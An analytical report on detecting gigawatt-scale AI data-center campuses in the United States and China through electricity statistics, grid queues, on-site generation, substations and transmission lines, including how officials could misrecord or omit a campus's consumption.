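The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of each server, the network and other IT equipment. A building with 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which use about 1.2 kilowatts each in this kind of rack, would therefore need 104 MW of IT power. Multiplying by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead, gives 146 MW, which is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 147 MW.

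It is reasonable to assume 50,000 B200s per building. Epoch AI credits the campus with just over a million H100-equivalents, or about 400,000 B200s, and its planned capacity of 1.2 GW implies eight buildings at 147 MW each. This only checks the arithmetic, since Epoch AI's power and computing figures come from the same analysis.

The six estimates for the campus's eight buildings together range from 1.1 to 1.5 GW. Epoch AI chose the value it considered most trustworthy and consistent rather than an average. That value is near the bottom of the range, about 140 MW below the midpoint. The agreement among the estimates is reassuring, but some of them may not be independent, because a company's statement, its permit and the size of its substation can all derive from one engineering plan.

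None of the six measures how much electricity the campus draws. The grid operator, ERCOT, publishes data that come closer: load distribution factors, which divide its total load among points on the network. FactSet's *ERCOT Prices Remain Steady Despite Record Load* (2026) used them to follow two substations beside the campus. By late August 2026, the substations' hourly peaks were together about 400 MW above their 2025 peaks, the largest new load in Texas that year.

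That increase is only 4% of the rise in ERCOT's July peak, so air-conditioning demand would have hidden it in the statewide figure, but it was clear at the two substations. The load data also showed a liquefied natural gas export terminal and a steel mill's expansion, so an analyst who saw 400 MW of new load at an unfamiliar substation would still need a permit or an image to identify the source.

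The 400 MW is also a minimum for what the campus could use, because it excludes the gas turbines and whatever the site already drew at its 2025 peak. Wilson and colleagues list about 350 MW of on-site gas for the first part of the campus. With those turbines at full output, the campus could have drawn at least 750 MW while the substations showed an increase of only 400 MW.

### Planned campuses that may never exist

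American filings describe many more campuses than developers will build. Projects seeking to connect to ERCOT total as much as 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record load, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. ERCOT's long-term forecast is for peak load to reach 154 GW by 2035 (Utility Dive, 2026). Even if these projects accounted for all of that growth, they would add only 63 GW, or 13% of the capacity requested.

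ERCOT also has a preliminary forecast of 368 GW for 2032, including more than 250 GW from large projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. The two forecasts differ by more than twice the grid's record load. ABC13 reports that ERCOT built its review process for 40 to 50 large projects but received 225 new requests in 2025. About 70% of the large projects seeking a connection are data centers.

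New rules may make the list more useful. Developers had to submit technical studies by July 10, 2026, and ERCOT (2026) planned to sort their projects into "base load", "studied load" and "excluded load". Base-load projects would keep their earlier allocation of capacity. The governor's audit then delayed the results.

The national forecasts have a similar problem. Wilson and colleagues added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with federal regulators. Forecast five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW by 2025, of which data centers made up about 90 GW. They think the data-center part is roughly 25 GW too high. An estimate based on chip shipments gave only 65 GW of new demand by 2030, and Cleanview was tracking about 60 GW of data centers due to open by 2029.

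The forecasts also seem to assume that new customers will run almost constantly. They imply a load factor of 96% for the new demand, compared with 82% for Dominion's large data centers and the 80% that Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, uses for planning. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) attributes part of the difficulty of forecasting to a lack of historical data on such facilities.

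Figures published since Grid Strategies' 2025 report, the newest on its *Load Growth Forecast Reports* page, give further reason to doubt the utilities' forecasts. Those forecasts imply that electricity use will grow by 5.7% a year and be 32% higher in 2030 than in 2025. EIA now expects growth of 2.1% in 2026 and 1.5% in 2027, so consumption would have to grow by more than 8% a year for the following three years to catch up. PJM has also cut its forecast for annual growth in the Dominion zone's summer peak from 6.3% to 5.4%. With a starting peak of 23.9 GW, this lowers the forecast peak ten years later by about 3.6 GW.

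The correction of 25 GW could be too large. The chip-shipment estimate dates from mid-2024, before much of the current construction boom, and EPRI's 2026 range for data-center demand in 2030 is 60% higher than its previous one. Forecasters may be more wrong about when the demand will arrive than about how large it will eventually be.

A planned campus that never gets built is a false positive in a search for data centers, but satellite images can usually show whether it has been built. Epoch AI adds a planned data center to its database only after construction has started, and only if it thinks the project has a good chance of completion. This excludes most of the capacity that will never be built, but it limits how far ahead Epoch AI can look to two or three years. In October 2025, sixteen gigawatt-scale data centers had planned opening dates in 2026 or 2027. Nearly all had initial permits,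 but only about half had begun construction.

### Campuses with their own gas plants

Utility filings can also miss real campuses that generate their own power. Wilson and colleagues describe at least six gigawatt-scale projects with planned on-site generation, including one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, with about 4.5 GW of gas and one in Utah with about 4 GW of gas and batteries. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found on-site generation in only 9% of the planned data centers it tracks, but those projects account for a third of the planned capacity.

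If the Homer City campus ran at 70% of 4.5 GW entirely on its own gas-fired power, it would use 27.6 TWh a year. That is nearly as much as the increase in Virginia's commercial electricity sales since 2019, but none of it would appear in Pennsylvania's commercial sales.

EIA's national total is more complete because it includes "direct use", electricity that factories and other large sites generate for themselves. Direct use accounts for most of the 142 TWh gap between the total consumption EIA forecasts for 2026 and the 4,164 TWh it forecasts in sales to homes, businesses and industry. A data-center campus that generates its own power could therefore raise national consumption without raising any utility's sales.

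A gas plant leaves other evidence, including an air permit and probably an entry in EIA's generator inventory. Its turbines are also visible from above, as they were at the first Colossus site. A developer who avoids the utility may make the campus easier to find, because a gigawatt power station is harder to overlook than a grid connection.

However, the turbines' capacity is a poor measure of the campus's load. A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines to cover repairs and breakdowns, so it might install ten 100 MW turbines to supply 800 MW reliably. Permitted turbines may also arrive late, since manufacturers have long backlogs.

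Epoch AI thinks most campuses that start on their own gas power will eventually connect to the grid. When one does, the utility's sales may jump by hundreds of megawatts even though the campus is running the same chips as before. An analyst watching only sales would mistake the date of the switch for the date the campus opened.

### Slow growth or disclosure

A 1 GW campus accounts for about 5.5 times as large a share of the growth in electricity consumption in the United States in 2026 as in China in 2025. This is because China started from 2.3 times as much consumption, and its consumption grew at 2.3 times the American rate.

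If American electricity consumption had grown by 5% in 2026 instead of 2.1%, a campus would have made up 4% of the increase rather than 10%. Although faster growth would have hidden the campus slightly more, an analyst could not have found it from national totals at either rate. Faster growth would not have changed the campus's air permits, chillers or substation readings.

Texas comes closest to testing whether fast growth in demand hides a data center. ERCOT's demand grew by 5% in the first nine months of 2025, about the same as China's that year, and its peaks rose even faster in the hot summer of 2026. The Abilene campus remained easy to follow because Crusoe had described it, satellites had photographed it, and ERCOT publishes data detailed enough to show two substations. American campuses therefore seem to be visible much more because of disclosure than because of slow growth in demand.

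Slow growth may still help indirectly, because a power shortage leads to paperwork as well as on-site turbines. Developers file requests and wait in a queue, and utilities that lack capacity have to ask regulators for new lines and plants. E&E News reports that applications for $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines in Texas have become the subject of a political dispute. A grid with ample spare capacity would generate fewer of these documents, even under the same disclosure laws.

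## Can Chinese electricity statistics isolate one campus?

An outsider cannot identify a gigawatt campus from China's total electricity consumption, but officials also publish figures for one data-center category and for some provinces and cities. A gigawatt campus would account for a large share of several of these figures. An outsider can use them to detect rapid growth in a known cluster of data centers, but they are much less useful for detecting a site that officials record under another category or leave out.

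### The national data-center category

The NEA reports the electricity use of internet data services every month. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) gives 49.4 TWh for the first half of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier, so the category's average load rose from 7.9 to 11.4 GW. A campus running steadily at 1 GW would have used 4.3 TWh over those six months, or 9% of the category's consumption and 29% of its growth. A campus of the same size would account for 1.8% of the growth in national consumption in 2025.

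Rounding is no more a problem here than in the national totals. Recent months give a rough idea of how much electricity the category would have used without the campus. The table's July figures come from China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026), its September figures from Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors* (2026), and its October figures from a later Xinhua report.

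| Month in 2026 | Electricity use (TWh) | Growth over a year earlier | Average load (GW) | Average load a year earlier (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 9.9 | 40.1% | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| September | 9.8 | 35.4% | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| October | 9.9 | 34.7% | 13.3 | 9.9 |

In 2025 the load rose by about 0.4 GW between July and October. Assuming the same rise in 2026 would have given an October forecast of 13.7 GW, which was off by 0.4 GW. If that error is typical, a new 1 GW campus would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.5 at full load, or 1.5 to 2 at 60–80% of its capacity. These ratios rest on a single error, which a hotter or cooler July would have changed because cooling takes more power in hot weather. Still, a gigawatt of load added all at once would probably be noticeable in this series.

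Campuses rarely reach full load all at once. The whole category has been adding roughly 0.3 GW a month, so a campus that grew by 0.1 GW a month, about as fast as Colossus 2 did, would look like part of the trend. A slowdown elsewhere could also hide its growth. The year-on-year increase in load shrank from 3.8 GW in July to 3.4 GW in October, and outside observers can't tell whether it would have shrunk further without a large new site.

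### Provinces and cities

A campus should be easier to detect in a smaller area's statistics, if its government publishes the right figure. The next table shows the effect of a steady 1 GW load at three levels below the nation, with the national data-center category for comparison.

| Series | Average load (GW) | Growth in a year (GW) | 1 GW as a share of load | 1 GW as a share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
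| Guangdong, all electricity, January–April 2026 | 98.5 | 7.9 | 1% | 13% |
| Internet data services, first half of 2026 | 11.4 | 3.5 | 9% | 29% |
| Ulanqab, internet data services, first half of 2026 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 109% | 240% |
| Shenzhen, data centers, May 1–27, 2026 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 240% | 1,400% |

Electricity consumption in Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, grew by 8.77%, and each percentage point of growth equaled about 0.9 GW (Huanqiu, *算力用电创新高*, 2026). For a campus's load to be three times the usual forecast error, an analyst would have to predict the growth rate to within about a third of a percentage point. That would have been difficult in spring 2026, when heat came early and the grid serving Guangdong and four neighboring provinces set 20 load records before the end of May. Provincial totals are therefore only slightly more useful than national totals for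 isolating a campus.

The electricity use of a province's data centers would be much more useful, but official statements often give a growth rate without the total. Huanqiu reports that consumption at Guangdong's 307 data centers rose by 18.48% in the first four months of 2026 but doesn't give the amount. People's Daily's *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (2026) describes an NEA report that electricity use at the computing hub in Inner Mongolia, where Ulanqab and Horinger are, grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years. Use at the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub grew by 33.3% a year. The article gives no total consumption for either hub.

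Even a very high growth rate provides little information about individual sites unless total consumption is also known. If the Inner Mongolia hub used 5 TWh in 2025, growth of 66.5% that year would mean 0.2 GW of extra load, about as much as VNET's campus uses. If the hub used 20 TWh, the same rate would mean 0.9 GW.

*China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (Yicai Global, 2026) quotes a researcher at State Grid Jibei, the grid company for northern Hebei, as saying that data centers take more than 10% of the electricity in its service area. Suppose the area uses 200 TWh a year and data centers take exactly a tenth. A new campus drawing one gigawatt all year would raise their share to almost 14%. An analyst would notice that change if the company regularly published the share to the nearest percent, but a single interview figure of "more than 10%" is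 too imprecise to show it.

The statistics have the best chance of isolating one campus in Ulanqab. Data services there used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, 85.2% more than a year earlier, according to local figures reported by Caixin Global. If the local bureau rounded to the nearest terawatt-hour, the average load could have been between 0.8 and 1.0 GW. Adding a campus running at a full gigawatt would have roughly doubled the total.

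A known campus may already be visible in that series. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's site had no buildings operating in the first half of 2025 and 221 MW of IT power throughout the first half of 2026. With Epoch's usual allowances for overhead and idle equipment, the site would have drawn an average of 0.19 to 0.25 GW, about half of Ulanqab's 0.42 GW increase. This is encouraging, but as in Virginia, nobody could have traced the growth to one campus from the totals alone.

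The city's figure for the second half of 2026 should be a better test, because Envision's Galaxy campus opened there on August 6. If the campus ran at a quarter of its planned 2 GW from then through December, it would add about 1.8 TWh to a half-year total that was 4 TWh before it opened. A much smaller rise would suggest that the campus was mostly empty or that officials had recorded its electricity somewhere else.

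A gigawatt campus would stand out in the electricity statistics of a city with modest data-center growth, such as Shenzhen. Data centers there used 0.273 TWh in the first 27 days of May, up 20.12%, and one such campus would more than triple their load. An analyst would look first in Guangming district, where data-center consumption rose by 85.31%.

Analysts could monitor the whole country this way only if many more cities published these figures. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) maps the eight computing hubs and ten data-center clusters that the government has named. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the hubs to hold over 70% of China's computing capacity through 2060. Ten good local data series might therefore cover most announced growth, but a builder could avoid them by choosing a city outside the hubs.

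### What internet data services leaves out

China's computing centers used 170 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average load of 19.4 GW, according to a May 2026 NEA statement reported in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* (Liao, 2026). The published monthly figures and growth rates imply that internet data services used only about 78 TWh that year. That category therefore seems to cover less than half of computing centers' electricity use, and the other 92 TWh or so, equal to 10.5 GW of steady load, must be in other categories.

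The 170 TWh figure covers a type of facility, while the figure for internet data services covers a type of business. The National Bureau of Statistics defines internet data services as internet-based activities such as big-data processing, cloud storage, cloud computing and blockchain. It classifies telecom operators, internet access, search engines, games and online platforms separately.

*国民经济行业分类* (2017), China's industrial classification standard, assigns each unit to the industry that contributes the largest share of its value added. If value added can't be calculated, the standard uses sales or staff numbers instead. It treats work that a company does only for itself as ancillary, so a bank's internal data center is normally part of banking. If the grid companies classify their customers in the same way, they would count in-house data centers under their owners' industries.

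| Data center | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Site that a cloud company runs for customers | Internet data services |
| Site that a landlord rents out | Internet data services or internet access |
| China Telecom's data center | Telecom services |
| Search company's own site | Internet information services |
| Online marketplace's own site | Internet platforms |
| Carmaker's or bank's own site | Car manufacturing or banking |

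VNET rents out data center space, so the Ulanqab comparison depends on how officials classify such companies. The bureau's definition of internet access includes providing facilities that connect data storage and processing to the internet, which sounds a lot like VNET's business. If officials count VNET's campus under internet access, it can't explain any of the growth in Ulanqab's data services.

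Telecom companies probably account for a good part of the missing electricity. China Telecom, the country's largest data-center provider, has more than 500,000 racks, according to *China Telecom*, a case study by the mobile industry trade association GSMA. A traditional rack draws several kilowatts, according to Yicai Global. If every rack were in use and drew 3 to 5 kilowatts, China Telecom's racks would consume 13 to 22 TWh a year, or roughly 14–24% of the gap.

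A business can also change category without changing its electricity use. For example, a telecom operator might move its data centers into a subsidiary whose main business is cloud computing. Recorded electricity use for internet data services would then rise by the amount those data centers used, perhaps a gigawatt or more, even though no new chips had been switched on. Reclassification may account for part of the category's 44% growth, but there is no published figure for how much.

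*Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) gives further reasons why official totals are unreliable for this purpose. Small data centers often share a meter with the offices or factories around them. Several Chinese agencies oversee the industry, but they often leave the grid companies out of early planning. When a developer applies for a connection, the grid company typically relies on the developer's declared power demand, without details such as the number of racks or the type of cooling.

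Another approach is to subtract the estimated electricity use of all known data centers from the official total and see what remains. SemiAnalysis tracks data centers in China with a combined capacity of more than 24 GW. At 60–80% use, 24 GW would average 14 to 19 GW, compared with 19.4 GW in the NEA's total for 2025. Even if both counts covered the same sites and dates, the remainder could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 5 GW, so this comparison could not confirm or rule out several hidden campuses.

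Computing capacity has also grown much faster than the category's electricity use. Xinhua reports that China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, while internet data services used 35.4% more electricity that month. More efficient chips can explain some of the difference. Idle chips and data centers counted in other categories could explain more, but it is impossible to tell from the two totals how much each contributed.

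### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts of Chinese data centers' average power demand in 2030 differ by more than 50 GW. The NEA expects them to use 800 TWh that year and Wood Mackenzie 774 TWh, each about 6% of national consumption. The Star reported that BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research service, expects 329 TWh. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, an analysis by the consultancy Rystad Energy, forecasts 289 TWh.

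| Forecaster | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Average load in 2030 (GW) | Use in 2025 (TWh) | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEA | 800 | 91 | 170 | 36% |
| Wood Mackenzie | 774 | 88 | About 200 | 31% |
| BloombergNEF | 329 | 38 | About 131 | 20% |
| Rystad Energy | 289 | 33 | About 121 | 19% |

Only the NEA's figure for 2025 is a published total. The others follow from the growth each forecaster expects. They differ by as much as 9 GW of average load, so the disagreement over how much electricity data centers already use is equivalent to several gigawatt campuses. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* found a similar spread in 2025, with estimates for that year ranging from about 100 to 200 TWh.

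Different starting points explain only a small part of the disagreement about 2030. If BloombergNEF had started from the NEA's 170 TWh and kept its own growth rate, it would have forecast about 427 TWh, 373 TWh below the official figure. The rest must come from different expectations of growth. The forecasters broadly agree on national consumption in 2030, since their percentages imply totals of roughly 12,600 to 13,700 TWh.

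Recent data fit the higher forecasts better. Internet data services used 34.7% more electricity in October 2026 than a year earlier, close to the 36% annual growth that the NEA's forecast implies and well above BloombergNEF's 20%. But growth has been slowing, from 44% in the first half of the year, and the category covers less than half of the electricity included in the forecasts.

The 54 GW gap between the NEA and BloombergNEF forecasts affects how hard it will be to detect a single campus in later years. It does not represent an analyst's uncertainty about next month, for which last month's figure is a far better guide than any five-year forecast. On the NEA's path, data centers would add an average of 14 GW of load a year, and a new 1 GW campus would make up 7% of that. On BloombergNEF's path, they would add 4.5 GW a year, and the campus would make up 22%. If the NEA is right, a gigawatt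 campus will be harder to pick out of the data-center total at the end of the decade than it is now.

### Recording a campus under another heading

A government that wanted to hide a campus could have the grid company record its electricity use under another category. High-tech and equipment manufacturing would be convenient because the sector is large and the campus might pass for a chip factory in the records. According to China Daily, the sector used 600.8 TWh in the first half of 2026, an average of 138 GW, and its load had grown by 12 GW in a year. A gigawatt campus would be 0.7% of that load and 8% of that growth.

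Misreporting the campus under another industry would be easier to notice in detailed local statistics. The Guangzhou Statistics Bureau publishes the city's electricity use by industry in units of 10,000 kWh, which a gigawatt campus would use in 36 seconds. In 2023 the city's power and heating companies used 8.7 TWh themselves, and the category "other manufacturing" used 2.7 TWh. Adding a full year of a 1 GW campus's consumption would double the first figure or quadruple the second. But officials willing to misreport the campus could also spread its consumption over many industries or omit it from the table.

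Chinese law gives statisticians a reason to publish less detail. Article 28 of the Statistics Law, quoted in the National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), forbids anyone to release survey data that could identify a single respondent. A small city with one huge data center might therefore have to combine that industry's figures with those of other industries, although a separate figure would be most useful there. Article 11, quoted in the Beijing Statistics Bureau's *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026), also requires statisticians to protect state and commercial secrets.

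The law punishes companies that submit false data, but the largest fine is 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), which is trivial compared with the cost of a gigawatt campus. The fine would not deter a company if the government itself had ordered the false report.

### Leaving a campus out

If officials omitted the campus from consumption statistics, its electricity might still appear in generation statistics. An analyst could subtract reported consumption and normal grid losses from generation and look for an unexplained gigawatt.

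The published figures are too inconsistent to isolate one campus. Carbon Brief's *China's clean energy pushes coal to record-low 53% share of power* pointed out that for May 2024 the National Bureau of Statistics reported 718 TWh of generation, while the NEA reported 775 TWh of consumption. The country appeared to have used 57 TWh more than it produced, a difference of 77 GW in average load. Much of the gap arises because the bureau's monthly series leaves out rooftop solar and, according to the energy think tank Ember, covers only companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan. An analyst can estimate the missing generation, but the estimate would have to be correct to within a few hundred megawatts to reveal one campus.

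Heritage Foundation's *China Gets Greener?* describes an older case of electricity missing from the statistics, in which power plants and mines operated without permission and their output went unreported. Executives told reporters that local officials had stopped power plant managers from reporting the full fall in demand to Beijing (Taipei Times, 2012). The officials wanted the economy to look stronger. Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice* adds that local officials sometimes have reasons to understate electricity figures.

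Researchers have nevertheless tended to trust China's electricity data more than its figures for economic output. Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, used electricity data to check whether provinces were exaggerating their growth. He reasoned that officials are most likely to manipulate politically sensitive numbers at politically sensitive times, and that few people paid attention to electricity figures. This is a weaker reason to trust data-center figures today, because state media now report them every month as a sign of economic progress. *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a regional conference in August where a new index ranked places by their green computing power.

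Given that attention, most local officials would gain from overstating data-center consumption, so a search based on their figures would be more likely to flag barely used campuses than to miss busy ones. A secret national project would reverse the incentive, but only for the few officials who knew about it, and they would have to keep ambitious local bureaus from publicizing the growth.

Grid company staff could identify a campus much more reliably than outsiders because they have the meter readings. Wang and colleagues cite models that distinguish data centers from other buildings by their pattern of electricity use, with an accuracy above 85–90%. Data centers run day and night, while electricity use in offices and shopping malls varies with the number of people inside. But at 90% accuracy, a search of 1,000 other buildings could produce about 100 false alarms, and a smelter's steady load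 resembles a data center's much more than an office's does. Yicai Global reports that grid operators can monitor the meter and the substation but not the computing inside.

### Delays and discontinued series

National figures appear with little delay. The NEA released its data for the first half of 2026 on July 15, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China's Power Use Rises as AI, High-tech Industries Drive Demand* (2026). It released its October data on November 23. Shenzhen's figures for the first 27 days of May were public before the month ended. Detailed yearbooks are much slower. Guangzhou's 2024 edition has data for 2023, so a campus that opened in January might not affect a published table for well over a year. None of these figures can reflect a campus until its machines start.

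Losing a data series altogether would be worse, and Chinese energy officials have stopped publishing data before. Dialogue Earth's *Clean energy use data missing from gov release* reported that the NEA's monthly release on June 28, 2024 no longer gave separate operating hours for wind and solar plants. Those hours had been falling as the grid struggled to absorb new plants. Semafor's *China halts data on wasted energy* cites Bloomberg's view that China often quietly drops unflattering reports.

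The agency then stopped publishing monthly provincial data on curtailment, the wind and solar power that grids turn away. Buckton (2026) dates this to March 2026 in *China's clean-energy boom runs into the limits of its power grid*. SMM's *PV 91.2%! National New Energy Grid Connection and Consumption in March 2026* (2026) still gave provincial figures for March when it appeared on May 9, so March was probably the last month covered. Official national rates for the first half of the year were about 9%, while two research groups that adjusted for the weather put curtailment at just over 26%. Outsiders can replace the missing data with their own estimates, but estimates that differ this much from official rates would be useless for finding a single campus.

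Companies have stopped sharing data too. In 2020 several large power producers stopped issuing the daily coal-use reports that economists relied on to follow factory activity, according to the SCMP. More data has disappeared outside energy. *China investors vexed as economic data slips into information black hole* (Jennings) reported that China had paused publication of its youth unemployment rate after it reached a record 21.3%, and that statistics bureaus at several levels of government had dropped hundreds of series. *How Bad Is China's Economy?* (Feng and Douglas, 2025) found that by 2025 the missing data included land sales, cremations and soy sauce production. Officials usually gave no reason.

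Some Chinese statistical series have disappeared, but so far the NEA publicizes data-center electricity use every month, and cities such as Ulanqab use it to advertise. Most of the series that disappeared had become embarrassing, whereas rapid growth in AI computing makes the government look good. That could change if officials came to see the figures as useful to a rival. Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* argues that China already presents its economic data selectively as part of its competition with the United States.

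The sudden end of a city's data-center series would be weak evidence that something important was being built there, because many series end for many different reasons. An analyst could check with a satellite image of the city, which would be inexpensive.

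## Do power plants, transmission lines and substations point to the load?

A campus can't appear in electricity statistics until its machines start, but the equipment that powers them has to be in place first. In China, following the construction of most new power plants, lines and substations won't lead an outsider to a particular customer, because they feed a shared grid that moves power between provinces. The main exception is a substation that steps power down for one customer.

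### How long-distance lines separate plants from customers

An ultra-high-voltage (UHV) line lets a power plant serve customers more than a thousand kilometers away. If the line uses direct current, plants at the sending end feed a regional grid, and a converter station changes that grid's alternating current to direct current. A second converter station at the far end changes it back and feeds another regional grid, which supplies cities and factories through ordinary lines. Because the power passes through both grids, nobody can match a particular plant to a particular customer.

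*China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) reports that China had 43 UHV lines in service by July 2026 and that its transfer capacity between regions exceeded 380 GW. S&P Global counted 46 lines at the end of 2025, with 370 GW of capacity. Li's count may leave out lines owned by China Southern Power Grid, which serves five southern provinces.

*我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026) reports that 998 TWh of electricity moved between regions in 2025, an average of 114 GW. The northwestern grid alone sent out 411 TWh, or about 47 GW on average, according to Solarbe. A new gigawatt plant in the northwest could therefore be meant to supply other regions rather than a new local customer.

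A new campus does not need a new power plant either. The official curtailment rate of about 9% implies that grids did not use roughly 124 TWh of available wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, an average of 28 GW. Much of this curtailment happens around midday, so a campus would need other power at night, which existing coal plants could provide.

### Power plants and UHV lines as clues

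The table shows how much of each kind of infrastructure China builds and how well each kind points to a customer. The substation figure is a rough estimate.

| Infrastructure | Recent construction | Usual customer | How far it narrows a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, gas and hydropower plants | About 110 GW in 2025 | Shared grid | Very little, unless a factory or campus owns the plant |
| Nuclear plants | 1.1 GW in 2025 | Coastal grids | To a few known sites, but not to a customer |
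| Wind and solar farms | About 440 GW in 2025 | Shared grid | Very little, unless the farm has its own line to a customer |
| UHV lines | Four in 2025 | Whole provinces | To a region at best |
| Substations of 220 kilovolts (kV) or more | Perhaps 400–850 a year | Mostly cities, sometimes one customer | To a single site if the customer owns it |

China would add about 110 coal, gas and hydropower plants a year, or roughly two a week, if each had a capacity of 1 GW. A captive coal plant, which a factory owns and runs for itself, is more informative. A gigawatt captive plant beside a row of large halls, with no smelter or steelworks nearby, would be strong evidence of a data center. But a Chinese developer has little reason to build one. Liao Yu of the China-Germany Innovation Alliance told Yicai Global that Chinese computing companies generally rely on the grid and may not even need energy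 specialists, whereas some big American ones secure their own supplies, sometimes with on-site gas plants.

Renewed activity at a closed coal plant is also ambiguous. The government's power-system plan for 2026–2030 encourages owners to reuse such sites for batteries or for machines that stabilize the grid's voltage. Either use could explain trucks and new electrical equipment at the site.

Nuclear plants are much easier to list. EIA's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026) counts 60 reactors at 18 sites and 36 more under construction at 19 sites. Nearly all are on the coast, near large cities that already need the power. Chinese builders take five to seven years to finish a reactor, so a secret campus that waited for its own would give years of warning.

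Small reactors could eventually make it easier to link a power plant to its customer. In China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026), the chairman of the company building Linglong One, China's first small commercial reactor on land, says such reactors could be built where data centers need power. But Linglong One produces only about 100 MW, so a gigawatt campus would need about ten, and together they would attract more attention than the campus.

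Wind and solar farms are too numerous to point to a data center by themselves. Under the government's plan, total generating capacity would rise from 3,890 GW in 2025 to 5,400 GW in 2030. That is about 300 GW a year, a little over half of what China added in 2025, although nuclear additions would have to speed up. An analyst would have fewer new plants to check, but they would still outnumber gigawatt campuses by hundreds to one.

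Ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines are few and easy to spot. Global Transmission's *China completes 46 UHV projects* counts 22 alternating-current lines and 24 direct-current lines, and the direct-current lines have about 48 converter stations between them. Enerdata's *China plans 15 new ultra-high voltage transmission lines* (2026) reports that State Grid, the larger of the two main grid companies, will add about three lines a year until 2030. But a direct-current line typically carries around 8 GW, most of it for millions of existing customers. An analyst who found the receiving station would learn which province had gained power, but not who was using it.

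A transmission line near a group of data centers may not supply them. Datong, in Shanxi province, has several large data centers, and builders are finishing a 1,000 kV line there. 东方财富网's *绿电支撑算力产业集聚 山西大同数据经济核心产值超200亿元* (2026) reports that the line will carry power from Datong to the Beijing area from June 2027. Its construction is therefore not a sign that local demand is growing.

### What a gigawatt connection needs

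A campus drawing a gigawatt from the grid needs a high-voltage connection because the current would otherwise be too large. For the three-phase alternating current that grids use, the formula is:

Current = power ÷ (1.732 × voltage × power factor)

The power factor allows for current that flows without doing useful work, and 0.95 is a reasonable value for a large site.

We can use a new substation in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, to estimate how many lines that current would need. *呼和浩特两项500千伏电网工程投产* (高, 2026) reports that the 500 kV Huangheshao substation began operating on December 4, 2026. Three 220 kV lines will later connect it to computing projects of China Mobile, China Telecom and others, and will be able to supply them with 1,658 MW. That is about 550 MW, or 1,500 amps, per line. The table assumes that every line can carry 1,500 amps.

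| Voltage | Current for 1 GW (amps) | Lines needed | Lines needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 kV | 5,500 | 4 | 5 |
| 220 kV | 2,800 | 2 | 3 |
| 500 kV | 1,200 | 1 | 2 |

Lines at 110 kV usually have thinner wires, so the real number at that voltage would be higher. A gigawatt campus would therefore almost certainly connect at 220 kV or above, as much smaller sites already do. Capacity Media's *Chindata turns up voltage to 220kV to save cost and energy* describes a 360 MW campus that switched from a planned 110 kV supply to 220 kV, partly because doing so removed one stage of voltage conversion and saved about 60% of the floor area. Three supplies of that size would be enough for a gigawatt.

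The campus also needs transformers to step down the voltage. Engineers rate them in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which equal megawatts divided by the power factor, so a 1 GW load needs about 1,050 MVA. Five 240 MVA transformers, a common size at 220 kV, would carry the load, and a sixth would serve as backup. The builder would probably divide them among two or three substations on the site. Upstream, the grid company would need the equivalent of one of Huangheshao's two 1,200 MVA transformers, plus another as backup.

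The customer's substation is the most informative because it serves only one user, and the combined rating of its transformers limits the load. The lines also lead to the campus. The 500 kV hub upstream is less specific. Huangheshao, for example, will supply several data centers, strengthen the grid in eastern Hohhot and carry away the output of a nearby power plant, so its size is weak evidence of any one data center's load. An ordinary city can also need similar equipment. 新华社 reported that a 500 kV substation and a 220 kV one opened side by side in June 2026 in Jiaxing, a city near Shanghai whose peak load exceeds 13 GW.

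### How many substations an analyst would have to check

The length of new transmission line gives a rough idea of how many large substations China builds each year, which published totals do not show. 丁 and colleagues report 47,529 km of new lines at 220 kV and above in 2025. The four new UHV lines probably account for about 5,400 km of that, based on the average length of existing ones. If China built one substation for every 50 to 100 km of the remaining line, it built roughly 400 to 850 that year.

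Data centers would account for only one in twenty to one in eight new large substations. 人民日报海外版's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026) reports an official forecast that computing sites' electricity use will grow by at least 100 TWh a year through 2030, which adds 11.4 GW of average load annually. If the sites use 60–80% of their connection capacity, they would need 14 to 19 GW of new connections a year, or 40 to 53 substations the size of Chindata's. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a list of several hundred substations is short enough for a small team to check with satellite images.

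The substations are harder to recognize than American ones because many are indoors. They can also be very compact, since gas insulation lets high-voltage parts sit close together. A planned 220 kV substation at the Zhonglian data-center base in Datong covers 1,978 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field, according to its owner's environmental report, 山西中云智谷数据科技有限责任公司's *中联绿色大数据产业基地三期220kV变电站项目* (2026).

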